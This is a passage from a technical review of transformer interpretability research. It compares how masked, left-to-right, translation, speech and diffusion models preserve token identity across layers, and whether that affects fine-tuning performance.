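Rare tokens also have less influence on other positions in the lower layers of the masked model than in the other two models. Voita and colleagues suspect that training with masks and random tokens teaches the model not to rely on a token before processing its context. Adding random tokens in training removed the extreme influence of rare tokens in both the left-to-right model and the translation encoder. This supports their explanation, but a model that relies less on visible tokens could still retain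 their identity.

In the masked model, the influence of neighbouring words peaks at layer 2, and grammatical supertags become less prominent in the higher layers. Both findings are consistent with the model rebuilding the token, but fading context could also produce the late rise in the cluster estimate. In the example with 101 coordinates, adding context lowered the estimate even though the word stayed in the hidden state. Removing context would raise the estimate again without adding any information about the word.

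The timing fits this account only loosely. Adjacent words begin to fade after layer 2, but the token's identity doesn't return until the top two layers. Other parts of the context may stay prominent for longer.

### Four corruption schemes

A later experiment on the corruption scheme separates copying from inference much better. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) repeated the mutual information measurement on four 24-layer masked models that differed in how training treated the selected tokens. The table gives the shares of all tokens in the text.

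| Scheme | Masked | Random | Unchanged, with a label | Right answer at a visible token with a label | Late rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks only | 40% | 0% | 0% | No such tokens | No |
| Masks and unchanged tokens | 40% | 0% | 5% | Always the visible token | Yes |
| Masks and random tokens | 35% | 5% | 0% | Almost never the visible token | No |
| 80/10/10 | 32% | 4% | 4% | The visible token in half the cases | Yes |

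All four models lose information about the input token at first, so this loss doesn't require random tokens that make the input unreliable. The information returns in the upper layers only if the model is also trained to predict unchanged tokens.

All four models learn to infer missing words from context, so this ability alone can't cause the rise. When training uses only masks, it never scores the model's output at a visible token. No later layer uses the top hidden states either, so nothing trains the model to make a visible token readable there.

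The scheme with masks and unchanged tokens is the most revealing, because the late rise still appears even though the model does not need the context to predict a visible token. In this scheme b is zero and r is 1, so copying the visible token is always right. With random tokens and no unchanged ones, a and r are both zero. Training then rewards the model for discarding the visible token, and Wettig and colleagues did find that information about it disappears faster.

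Context is unlikely to fully explain the rise, although Wettig and colleagues describe it as information restored from the context. In their training results, the loss on unchanged tokens is very small, but the model with 40% masks has a perplexity of 69.4 on the tokens it has to infer. This is equivalent to choosing among about 69 equally likely tokens, or 6.1 bits of uncertainty. Even with 15% masks, the perplexity is 17.7, or 4.1 bits. Unchanged tokens appear in the same partly masked sentences, so if the model inferred them from context alone, its loss on them should be about as high.

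The model must therefore use the visible token to identify it at the top of the network. This doesn't show where the information is in the middle layers. It could remain in the token's own hidden state, or attention could copy it to other positions and later bring it back.

The comparison is limited because Wettig and colleagues trained each model only once and published the curves as a plot. Their estimate also has the weaknesses described in the previous section, so the initial loss may again be a loss of readability. But the four models have the same architecture and differ little in training apart from the corruption scheme, so it is hard to attribute the presence or absence of a late rise to anything but that scheme.

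### Why BERT shows no clear dip

The learned map of Brunner and colleagues recovers BERT's input tokens less and less often with depth, down to 93% at the last layer, with no clear late rise. One would expect a dip and a late rise in BERT too, because Devlin and colleagues trained it with the 80/10/10 scheme.

Brunner and colleagues also measured how strongly each input token affects a hidden state. They took the derivative of the hidden state hⱼ at position j with respect to each input vector xᵢ, which shows how much hⱼ moves when xᵢ changes slightly. They then divided the size of each derivative by the total over all tokens k:

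c(i, j) = ‖∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂hⱼ/∂xₖ‖.

The median contribution of a position's own token, c(j, j), is 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% at the end. The final figure is still five or six times what each token would contribute if all contributed equally, because the average text has more than 50 tokens. In the first three layers, a position's own token always contributes the most. By layer 6, another token contributes more at 18% of positions, and in the last two layers at 30%.

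A token can contribute little to a hidden state and still be easy to recover. Suppose a represents a position's own token and b its context. If the hidden state stores 0.1a in one coordinate and 0.9b in another, the token contributes 10%, and multiplying the first coordinate by ten recovers a exactly. If the hidden state is the single number 0.1a + 0.9b, the token still contributes 10%, but a and b are no longer separate. Contributions measure how much the hidden state changes when the input changes slightly, while recovery depends on how the hidden state arranges the information.

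In BERT's last layer, another token contributes more than the original token to the hidden state at 30% of positions, but the learned map fails to identify the original at only about 7%. So at least 23% of tokens can be identified even though another token contributes more. The model may have kept these tokens in separate directions or rebuilt them from context, and the contribution measure can't distinguish between the two.

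If BERT's upper layers exposed the token by removing its context, the token's contribution would probably grow again in those layers, but it keeps shrinking all the way to the top. This is some evidence against such a process in BERT, though not necessarily in the 2019 masked model, for which nobody has published this measure.

#### Measure, depth and next-sentence training

The curves most likely differ because the measures differ. The learned map can identify a token that clustering misses, and it has to choose only among the tokens of one sentence. If a linear map can still identify the token in BERT's middle layers, the upper layers have little to rebuild.

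Brunner and colleagues compared hidden states directly with input vectors, without a learned map, and also found no return of token identity. The neighbour test of Voita and colleagues instead compares hidden states with each other. If the top layers encoded each token in a new way, the hidden states for all occurrences of "cat" could move closer together while moving further from the input vector for "cat". The neighbour test would then show a rise, while the direct comparison would show a fall.

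Depth is a less convincing explanation. BERT-base has 12 layers and the 2019 model has six, but Wettig and colleagues found the late rise in 24-layer models.

Another difference is that BERT was also trained on next-sentence prediction, which means judging whether one passage follows another using only the hidden state of a special symbol at the start of the text. Brunner and colleagues suggest that a final training phase for this task changed the last layer, because the task doesn't use the other hidden states. They point out that a map trained on layer 11 does much worse on layer 12.

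However, Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on the sum of the masked-prediction and next-sentence-prediction losses throughout, so there was no such final phase, and the last layer always had to support masked prediction as well. Brunner and colleagues also examined versions of BERT trained further on two classification tasks. Matching tokens across the last layer by straight-line distance became much harder, but matching them by direction changed far less. This further training dropped masked prediction, so it probably exaggerates the effect next-sentence prediction had on the original model.

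Applying both measures to the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures. Wettig and colleagues' models would suit this well because they were trained without next-sentence prediction and their different corruption schemes lead to different curves.

### Later encoders

Newer masked models have changed the amount of masking and dropped next-sentence prediction. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, which has 22 or 28 layers and predicts 30% of the tokens. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) uses the same architecture for Icelandic and lowers the rate from 30% to 15% in the last part of training.

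We can't tell from these rates whether to expect a late rise. If the results of Wettig and colleagues apply here, the rise should appear only where some of the selected tokens stay unchanged. A higher rate may still affect how the model uses visible tokens, since it leaves fewer of them as context.

Warner and colleagues evaluated ModernBERT on language understanding, retrieval and code, but these tasks don't measure how readable a token is in each layer. *Give it Space!* probed masked encoders layer by layer, but for position rather than token identity. Testing token identity in ModernBERT would show whether the pattern holds in a deep model with a newer design. Most of its layers restrict attention to a window of 128 tokens, so the test could also show whether it matters how far a position can attend.

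### Swapping the token midway

Swapping hidden states between two texts would test more directly where the token's identity comes from. Busigin and Pinter used such swaps to study word fragments in left-to-right models. One could run "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the mat" separately through the six-layer masked model and, after layer 4, just before the curve rises, replace the hidden state at "cat" with the one at "dog". The top two layers would then run as usual, and their output at that position would show which animal the model predicts.

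The two words should be about equally likely in the sentence. A second exchange would keep the hidden state at "cat" and replace those at all other positions. Each explanation predicts a different pair of results.

| Hidden states from the "dog" text | If the token stays at its own position | If other positions hold a copy | If the model infers it from the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the animal | "dog" | "cat" | No preference |
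| At all other positions | "cat" | "dog" | No preference |

Real models may combine these processes, so the change in the relative probabilities of "cat" and "dog" would be more informative than the top answer alone. Repeating the first exchange after every layer would also help. At the embeddings, the answer should be "dog", because no other position has received information about the animal. After the top layer, the answer must also be "dog", because no further attention follows. If it is "dog" at every layer, the token's own hidden state has carried the identity throughout. If the preference for "dog" weakens in the middle layers, the model relies on other positions there.

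A model trained with the 80/10/10 scheme could complicate the result by treating the new hidden state as a corrupted token. If other positions contain traces of "cat", the model might predict "cat" even though the hidden state clearly identifies "dog". Wettig and colleagues trained a model with only masks and unchanged tokens, so it never had to correct a visible token. Running the same exchange on that model would help to distinguish this kind of correction from a loss of the token's identity in the hidden state.

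## Whether the objective or another difference in training is the cause

The four masked models of Wettig and colleagues differed little except in their corruption scheme. The 2019 comparison isolates the effect of the objective less well, because changing the objective also changes other things, such as which words a position can attend to and whether the input contains masks.

### What changes along with the objective

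| Difference | Left-to-right model | Masked model | Translation encoder | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Current and earlier tokens | Both sides | Both sides | Why the token doesn't return in the left-to-right model |
| Label at a position | Next token | Same token, at 15% of positions | None | The fall in the left-to-right model and the late rise in the masked one |
| Input in training | Intact | 12% masks, 1.5% random tokens | Intact | The early fall in the masked model |
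| Use of the top layer | Prediction | Prediction | Input to a decoder | The mild decline in the translation encoder |

Any two of the models differ in three of these four respects, so no pair isolates a single cause.

One-sided attention explains why a model can't recover a lost token, but not why the token fades. A model that saw only earlier text could still carry "cat" to the top layer if "cat" were also its label. The position of the label is a better candidate for the cause because it could account for two of the three curves.

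Input corruption is a weaker explanation. It might cause the early fall in information about token identity in the masked model, but this information also falls in the translation encoder, whose input is intact. Wettig and colleagues' model, which was trained with masks but no random tokens, showed the early fall too.

The table omits some differences, such as the length of training. The left-to-right model also gets a label at every position, which is about seven times as many labels per sentence as the masked model gets. The translation model learns from German sentences, which neither language model's training data includes.

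Voita and colleagues use "task" to mean the whole training procedure, so none of this contradicts their claim that the task shapes the hidden states. But it is still unclear which part of the task is responsible.

### How similar the models are overall

Voita and colleagues also compared the models without looking for any particular kind of information. They ran 5,000 sentences through two models at a time, took the hidden states of all tokens at the same layer, and used canonical correlation analysis to measure how similar the two sets were.

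The 512 numbers in one model's hidden states have no fixed correspondence to the 512 in another's, so they can't be compared one by one. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of the first model's numbers and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the tokens. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The version in the 2019 study gives more weight in this average to pairs that account for more of the hidden states.

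Suppose one model describes each animal by its size and tameness, and another by the sum and difference of those two numbers. Half the sum of the second model's numbers is the size, and half their difference is the tameness, so both correlations are 1. If the second model instead described each animal by its size and an unrelated number, the correlations would be 1 and 0, with a plain average of 0.5.

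Models trained with different objectives differed much more than models trained with the same objective from different random starting weights, so random initialization does not explain the contrast between objectives. The translation encoder and the masked model were also more similar to each other than either was to the left-to-right model.

Voita and colleagues suggest two reasons why the translation encoder is closer to the masked model than to the left-to-right model. Both models see the whole sentence, and both concentrate on the token at the current position, which the masked model has to reconstruct and the translation encoder has to help translate. These reasons correspond to the first two rows of the table, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The factors in the other two rows, corruption and the use of the top layer for prediction, seem to matter less for the hidden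 states as a whole. The translation encoder is closer to the masked model even though it shares intact input with the left-to-right model, and even though the two language models both use their top layer for prediction.

They may still matter for token identity, because the models group differently on the identity curves, where the translation encoder looks like a milder version of the left-to-right model. The two results are compatible because canonical correlation largely ignores how much of the distance between hidden states a token accounts for, while clusters and nearest neighbours depend on it.

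### Adding random tokens to intact input

Only one experiment in the 2019 study varied just one of the factors in the table. Voita and colleagues trained additional left-to-right and translation models in which each input token had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. They kept the attention, the labels and the use of the top layer the same.

This change removed the extreme influence of rare tokens on other positions, which the translation encoder had shown only in its first layer. Intact input alone was therefore enough to explain that influence.

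Replacement would affect rare tokens in particular. Suppose 10% of positions are replaced with tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000. A given token then appears as a replacement at 0.1/32,000 of positions, or about 3 in a million. If it makes up one in a million tokens of normal text, it appears as a genuine token at only 0.9 in a million positions, so it is genuine just 22% of the time. The word "the", at perhaps 5% of normal text, is genuine almost every time. A model trained this way should therefore predict better if it relies on a rare token only when the context supports it.

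An earlier study by Voita and other co-authors found an attention head in the first layer of translation encoders that points to the least frequent tokens in a sentence, whatever the language pair. Based on the replacement experiment, Voita and colleagues think this head probably results from overfitting.

They reported only the influence of tokens for these models, not the identity curves. The curve for the translation model would be especially useful. If "apple" replaces "cat" in the source and the decoder still has to write "Katze", the encoder needs to infer the original word from its context, much as a masked model does. If this encoder's curve dipped and then rose late, it would mean that corrupting the input can produce the masked model's curve without a label at the same position.

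### What a decoder needs from its encoder

The table gives no direct label for the translation encoder, but training adjusts the encoder as well as the decoder to reduce the decoder's errors. The German word "Katze" is therefore an indirect label for the position of "cat".

Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, measured how well each encoder layer predicts this indirect label. They froze a six-layer English-German model of the same base design as in the 2019 study. To find out which source words belong to which German word, they used the decoder's attention to the encoder. Its six layers with eight heads each give 48 tables of attention weights, which they combined into a single table A with learned proportions. If E contains the encoder's hidden states, one per row, then

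T = AᵀE

has one row for each German token. The row for "Katze" is a weighted average of the encoder's hidden states, and most of the weight should fall on "cat". A learned 512-by-512 matrix adapts this row to the decoder's own output layer, which stays frozen and scores every token in the vocabulary.

The output layer ranked the right token first in 40.73% of cases when Xu and colleagues used the encoder's input embeddings, and in 49.22% when they used the encoder's top layer. Accuracy rose by about one to two percentage points at each layer. A randomly initialized encoder reached 23.66% with either its input embeddings or its top layer, so its six untrained layers did not improve accuracy.

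The high starting value is partly trivial, because the model uses the same table of vectors for its input embeddings and its output layer, and about 14% of the English tokens also occur in the German translation. A name such as "Berlin" can pass through unchanged. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on Czech-English translation, where accuracy rose from 41.87% to 49.39%.

They also had the encoder translate without the decoder's layers, writing one output token for each source token. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Counting only single words, the embeddings scored 33.1, the top encoder layer 48.6 and the full model 62.0. On standard BLEU, which also counts longer sequences, the top encoder layer scored 13.45 and the full model 33.26. The encoder thus does much of the word choice, while word order and the fit between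 words depend on the decoder.

The 2019 curve may decline only mildly because a German word usually narrows down the English one a great deal. An encoder that moves towards "Katze" can therefore still distinguish "cat" from most other tokens. In a left-to-right model, the label at "cat" is "sat", which could follow hundreds of other words. What matters most may be how closely the label depends on the current token, and the decoder may matter mainly because it supplies a label that depends closely on that token.

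However, Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the source token can be identified, and translation accuracy can rise even as synonyms such as "big" and "large" become harder to tell apart. Their accuracy at each layer also depends on several positions, combined using the weights in A.

The 2019 study did not compare the same model's encoder with its decoder. The decoder attends only to earlier target tokens and predicts the next one, but it trains together with the encoder on a single loss. Xu and colleagues predicted the next target token from the decoder's layers with an accuracy of 13.72% at the embeddings, 34.13% after layer 3 and 70.80% by layer 6. If the current target token became harder to recover over the same layers while the source token stayed recoverable in the encoder, the loss alone could not explain the difference, because both halves share it. The decoder would still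 differ from the encoder in both its attention and its labels.

### Speech models with different targets

Speech models allow cleaner comparisons because researchers have trained many of them with the same kind of network and different targets. Instead of tokens, their transformer layers process "local features", a sequence of vectors that a stack of convolutional layers computes from the sound. Each vector covers a short slice of audio, and the transformer layers use two-sided attention. During training, masks hide some stretches of the input, and the model has to identify what is hidden.

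Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, examined wav2vec 2.0, which is trained to pick the true content of a masked stretch of speech from among wrong alternatives. They used canonical correlation to compare each transformer layer with the local features. The similarity falls through the lower layers and rises again in the upper ones, as if the model were reconstructing its input. They compare this pattern directly to the two phases of the masked language model.

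At least one of the last two layers departs from the trend. Pasad and colleagues left the audio unmasked for most of their analysis. When they masked parts of it and analyzed only those parts, the irregularity disappeared. This makes sense if training shapes the last layers mainly for masked positions, where the loss applies.

The rise below those two layers in wav2vec 2.0 is harder to reconcile with the text experiments. Wettig and colleagues' masks-only model also had labels only at masked positions, but information about its visible tokens did not return. The two results may not be comparable, because the measures differ and neighbouring slices of sound overlap in content far more than neighbouring words do. Still, the rise is a reason not to assume that every kind of masked model needs labels at visible positions for this information to return.

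Pasad and colleagues then looked at versions of wav2vec 2.0 that had been further trained to transcribe speech. The network and its attention stayed the same. The upper layers now moved further away from the input instead of returning to it, and in the larger model, trained on 60,000 hours of audio, the top six layers carried more information about the spoken word. The new targets were enough to remove the return, although this training also added transcripts and started from a model that was already trained.

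*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the comparison to eleven models. The return is strongest in models whose targets come from the local features, and weaker in HuBERT and similar models, whose targets are cluster labels from a middle layer of an earlier model. In a randomly initialized network, the hidden states hardly change from layer to layer, so the fall and return come from training.

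FaST-VGS is an exception because its upper layers also return towards the input, even though it learns only to match speech with images. Pasad and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The model started from the weights of wav2vec 2.0, so it may have inherited part of the pattern.

#### Separating the loss from the label

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differ in their loss as well as their targets. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, varied the two separately. Both models minimize a loss of the form

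L = −log [exp(sim(x, e_c)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, e_c′)/τ)],

where x is the model's output at a masked position, e_c is the vector for the correct label c, sim is cosine similarity, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates the candidates. The sum runs over all candidate labels c′. In HuBERT, the candidates are all the labels there are. In wav2vec 2.0, they are the correct label and a sample of labels from other masked positions in the same recording.

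Huo and Dunbar trained HuBERT with each of these losses on two sets of labels. One set came from clustering simple acoustic features, the other from clustering the sixth-layer outputs of a HuBERT model trained on the first set. All four models used the same architecture, recordings and number of training steps.

The choice of loss mattered much less than the choice of labels. With acoustic labels, the correlation between hidden states and spoken words peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its initial level. With labels from the sixth layer, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. Speaker information showed the opposite pattern, dropping clearly in the last layers with the sixth-layer labels.

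The second set of labels also had more clusters, 500 instead of 100, and depended on an earlier round of training. Huo and Dunbar at least partly tested whether each difference could be the cause. A third round of training, again with 500 clusters, raised the word correlation further. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as two rounds combined still behaved like the first-round models.

This result is the most direct evidence that the label matters more than the loss function. It supports the 2019 account if "objective" means what the model has to produce. Huo and Dunbar stress that the result covers only small masked models of this family and the properties they measured. A spoken word also spans many slices of sound, so losing its identity isn't the same as losing the identity of an input token.

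### Changing the direction of attention

Speech models also offer some evidence on attention. *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) keeps HuBERT's objective and compares different networks, including causal ones, which can't use later audio. In all of them, the similarity between hidden states and speech sounds increases with depth and peaks at or near the last layer. If one-sided processing by itself made a network lose information about the current position, this similarity should have declined in the causal models. But HuBERT's labels reflect speech sounds, so the result is only weak evidence about information that the labels don't require.

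For text, the closest case is a set of Llama 3 models that Skean and colleagues examined. Other researchers had enabled two-sided attention in the original left-to-right model and trained it further to produce better text embeddings. The version with two phases of unsupervised training had higher entropy within a text than the original, while the version with an additional supervised phase had lower entropy. Both versions have two-sided attention, so the direction of attention can't determine whether entropy rises or falls.

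Skean and colleagues also found higher entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math, which had additional training on mathematics and worked reasoning, than in Qwen 2.5. Training data can therefore shift this measure even in models that share an architecture, which adds to the doubts about their comparison of BERT with Pythia. They attribute BERT's high entropy to its access to the whole text and Pythia's dip to its next-token objective, but either factor could explain the contrast.

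### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models use two-sided attention and are similar in size to modern left-to-right models. They generate text by filling in a sequence of masks over several steps. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, learned this task from scratch. Dream, with 7 billion, started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model. According to *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025), LLaDA's architecture is similar to that of Llama3-8B.

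Dream has a combination of attention and labels that the 2019 models lack. *MDPO* (2025) explains that Dream still predicts the next token, and uses the prediction if that token is masked. If "sat" is masked in "the cat sat on the mat", LLaDA predicts it at the position of the mask. Dream predicts it from the hidden state at "cat", as a left-to-right model would, but that hidden state also contains information from "on the mat".

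If the position of the label makes a token's identity fade, the identity of "cat" should fade towards the top layers of Dream despite the two-sided attention. In LLaDA, as in Wettig and colleagues' masks-only model, the hidden state at "cat" has no label, so training should not create the same pressure to remove the token's identity, and that identity should not become stronger again in the late layers.

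Nobody seems to have published such a curve for a diffusion language model, although Rizwan and colleagues have measured input tokens layer by layer in recent left-to-right models. Existing layer-by-layer studies of diffusion models track the output. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares the token each layer would predict with the token the model finally generates. The final choice emerges gradually in two smaller models but appears abruptly at certain layers in Dream and LLaDA. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also tracks the final prediction, over the upper half of the layers in Dream and LLaDA. Tracking the output at a masked position shows how the prediction of the missing token develops, but not what happens to a visible token.

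Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, used cosine similarity to measure how much each layer changes the direction of the hidden states. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. In LLaDA, the similarity between successive layers stays above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13, then declines, with the largest changes in layers 24 to 31. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream has this plateau, and Dream follows Qwen2.5 closely at all depths.

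Goel and colleagues conclude that Dream retains the structure of the left-to-right model it started from. This is plausible, since *MDPO* reports that Dream's diffusion training used 580 billion tokens, about 3% of the 18 trillion that Qwen2.5 was trained on. But Dream also kept the next-token labels, which could preserve the same structure. Deciding between the two explanations would require a model that started from Qwen2.5 and then learned to predict each masked token at its own position.

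High similarity between layers doesn't show that the token's identity survives, either. In the earlier example with 101 coordinates, the word was stored in one coordinate of size 0.1, in a vector of length about 10. A layer that set this coordinate to zero would remove the word completely, yet the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after would be 0.99995.

Another test by Goel and colleagues is some evidence that LLaDA's early layers do little. When they skipped six of its 32 layers, mostly in the first 40 to 60% of the stack, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 kept 6% when they skipped six of its layers. But the test measured problem solving, and a model could solve the problems without keeping every input token readable at its own position.

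They also found that hidden states at neighbouring positions in LLaDA's lower layers have a cosine similarity above 0.9. At least part of this similarity may come from the masks rather than from a loss of token identity, because LLaDA processes many masks at once during generation and they all have the same embedding.

*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a better-matched pair of transformers, one left-to-right and one diffusion, with the same training data, computing budget and hardware. Measuring token identity in both would show whether the 2019 contrast reappears under a newer form of masked training. It would not isolate the cause, because the models still differ in attention direction and labels, and the diffusion model has an extra component that encodes how far denoising has progressed.

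## Whether keeping token identity makes a better pretrained model

Developers often pretrain a model on large amounts of plain text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for one task. In 2019, masked models such as BERT were better starting points for fine-tuning than left-to-right models. Voita and colleagues proposed an explanation based on their curves. By the top layer, a left-to-right model has discarded much of its information about the current and earlier tokens, and it never had access to the later ones, so its top hidden states represent neither the past nor the future well. The researchers did not fine-tune any models to test this hypothesis.

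### What the hypothesis predicts

The explanation combines a loss of token identity with a lack of access to later text. A model with one-sided attention cannot access later text even if it preserves the identity of every token, so one-sided attention alone could explain the advantage of masked models.

If losing token identity matters, masked models should have their largest advantage over left-to-right models at the top layer, where the 2019 results show token identity at its lowest in left-to-right models and recovered in masked models. The advantage should be smaller at the middle layers. It should also be largest on tasks about individual tokens, such as deciding whether "Paris" is a place or a person. Losing the identity of one token should matter less when a model judges whether a film review is positive, because many tokens contribute to that judgment.

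If access to later text matters, the advantage should be largest on tasks that require relating different parts of a text. It should shrink once a left-to-right model has learned to use two-sided attention.

Fine-tuning makes these predictions harder to test because it changes the model's weights, which can make a token readable again in the top layer if the information is still in the network.

### The same data under two objectives

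Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained masked and left-to-right models with 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of English web text, in the same order. They fine-tuned every model with two-sided attention, which let the left-to-right models use later text, although they had not been pretrained to do so.

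The table gives average scores out of 100, first for the masked model, with 40% of tokens masked, and then for the left-to-right model.

| Task | 210 million | 610 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences or pairs of sentences | 84.9 / 82.8 | 87.0 / 83.6 | 88.2 / 82.7 |
| Finding names in a text | 92.1 / 92.2 | 92.2 / 92.7 | 92.5 / 92.5 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 49.4 / 39.3 | 62.8 / 42.1 | 70.3 / 44.5 |
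| Retrieving relevant documents | 75.8 / 72.8 | 79.6 / 76.2 | 80.0 / 78.7 |

The prediction about individual tokens fails on finding names, the task that should suit it best because it requires a decision about every token. The masked models have no advantage there. At 610 million parameters, the left-to-right model scores half a point higher, though a masked model trained with 20% masking removed that lead by scoring 92.8.

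This doesn't rule out the hypothesis, because finding names depends more on a token's category than on its exact identity. A model that confused "Paris" with "London" could still label both as places. Question answering may depend more on exact identity, since the model has to match words in the question to words in the passage and mark where the answer starts and ends. The large gap in question answering fits both explanations, but it overstates the typical difference because one of the three question sets accounts for much of it. On that set, the 1-billion-parameter left-to-right model scored 4.9 and the masked model 56.0. On SQuAD, a more standard set, the scores were 70.5 and 79.9.

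The classification results fit the access explanation better. At 1 billion parameters, the masked model leads by 0.4 points on SST-2 (classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative) and by 12.5 points on MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). A general loss of token identity should lower scores on both tasks, but MNLI depends much more on relating words across the text.

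The masked models in this study may also lack the property that the hypothesis says makes a better model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues describe a scheme that replaces every selected token with a mask, never with a random token or the original. When Wettig and colleagues tested such a scheme, information about visible tokens did not return near the output. If that result holds here, these masked models did better without rebuilding their visible tokens near the output. They may still keep more information about those tokens than the left-to-right models do, because they don't have to use the same space to predict the next token.

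The number of labels also affects how the models compare. The left-to-right model is trained on a label at every position, whereas the masked model is trained on labels at 40% of them. After 5,000 of the 42,000 training steps, the left-to-right model with 610 million parameters was ahead on all four kinds of task, for example by 65.2 to 54.5 on retrieval. The masked model later overtook it on everything except finding names. A comparison of two pretrained models therefore depends partly on how long they were trained, regardless of what their top layers contain.

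### Training on a second objective

To test whether the disadvantage of left-to-right training is permanent, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave two finished 610-million-parameter models, one trained left to right and one trained only with masks, another 22,000 steps of masked training (about 52 billion tokens). The model first trained left to right ended slightly ahead on classification (88.4 to 87.5), finding names (92.7 to 92.1) and retrieval (80.7 to 80.5), but about a point behind on question answering.

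After 2,000 extra training steps, the former left-to-right model had made up about 70% of its original deficit in retrieval but only about 28% in question answering. A little training might be enough to make tokens readable again at the top layer. The slower progress in question answering suggests that the model also had to learn new ways of combining information across the passage, although nobody measured which layers changed.

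They also divided a fixed total of 42,000 steps between the objectives. A model trained on next-token prediction for the first 10,000 steps and on masked training for the rest beat the fully masked model on all four kinds of task. With an equal split, the model scored below the fully masked model on question answering, mostly because of the same unstable question set.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, reached a different conclusion with much more data. Their Ettin suite pairs masked and left-to-right models at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair share their data, architecture and training recipe and differ only in attention and objective. Most of the models were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the largest on about a third of that.

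Weller and colleagues then trained each model on the reverse objective, using 50 billion tokens for every size except the largest. The table shows accuracy on MNLI and a standard retrieval score.

| Training | MNLI, 400 million | MNLI, 1 billion | Retrieval, 400 million | Retrieval, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked only | 91.3 | 91.8 | 42.24 | 43.35 |
| Left-to-right only | 88.2 | 89.9 | 39.93 | 41.70 |
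| Left-to-right, then masked | 87.6 | 89.0 | 41.44 | 43.24 |
| Masked, then left-to-right | 89.4 | 90.5 | 39.69 | 40.77 |

On MNLI, the masked model with 400 million parameters beats the left-to-right model with 1 billion, and further training with masks doesn't help the left-to-right model. But left-to-right models do better on tasks that require generating text, averaging 59.0 against 50.7 for masked models at the largest size.

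Switching objectives affects the two tasks in the table differently. At all six sizes, models trained last on masked prediction do better at retrieval, whichever objective came first. On MNLI, models trained first on masked prediction always do better than those trained first on left-to-right prediction. If a weak top layer explained the differences on both tasks, the last objective should matter for both, because it determines what the top layer has to produce. The MNLI results instead suggest that the models learned something during the long first phase and kept it.

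Weller and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues to the amount of data. They argue that with only 100 billion tokens, left-to-right training benefits from having more labels. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in the size of the second training phase relative to the first. Both second phases used about 50 billion tokens, which was half as much as the first phase in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study and about 2.5% of it in Weller and colleagues' study.

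### Two-sided attention with next-token labels

The second phases also placed the label differently. Weller and colleagues used masked next-token prediction, in which the model attends in both directions and predicts each masked token from the position before it, as the diffusion model Dream does.

The scheme helps separate the two explanations because it gives the model access to later text without training it to make a token readable at its own position. In Ettin, it closed 65% of the retrieval gap at 400 million parameters and 93% at 1 billion, so most of the masked model's retrieval advantage doesn't seem to require a label at the token itself. The models that started out left-to-right were also trained further on high-quality text, which may account for part of the gain.

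The position of the label could in principle explain the remaining gap on MNLI, but Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues (2026) found in *BidirLM* that the same scheme can improve this kind of task. They converted small left-to-right models from the Gemma3 and Qwen3 families into text encoders, which turn text into vectors for other uses, and changed one thing at a time.

Gemma3 and Qwen3 both improved at retrieval and at labelling individual tokens when two-sided attention alone was switched on for fine-tuning, but they got worse on XNLI, a multilingual counterpart of MNLI, and on predicting scores for texts. After 10 billion tokens of masked next-token prediction, both models improved on all the tasks. The reported gains on XNLI were 0.8 points for Gemma3 and 2.7 for Qwen3.

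Access to later text is enough to improve token labelling, a task where lost token identity should have been the main problem. Two-sided attention gives the model more context for each label, but it doesn't by itself restore the information that pretraining taught the upper layers to discard, though fine-tuning may restore some of it. Masked training improves the results further, which suggests that a model has to learn how to use later text.

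Boizard and colleagues also show that a model whose final vectors work better without fine-tuning can be a worse starting point for fine-tuning. When they used the vectors without fine-tuning the model, contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching texts together and those of other texts apart, beat masked training by more than 13 points. But contrastive training alone reduced performance on tasks such as XNLI after fine-tuning.

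### Benefits in the lower layers

Next-token training can improve a model that already uses masked training. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted masked models with the ModernBERT design to medical text. One version used masked training throughout. Another switched to one-sided attention and next-token prediction, then returned to masked training for a tenth as many tokens.

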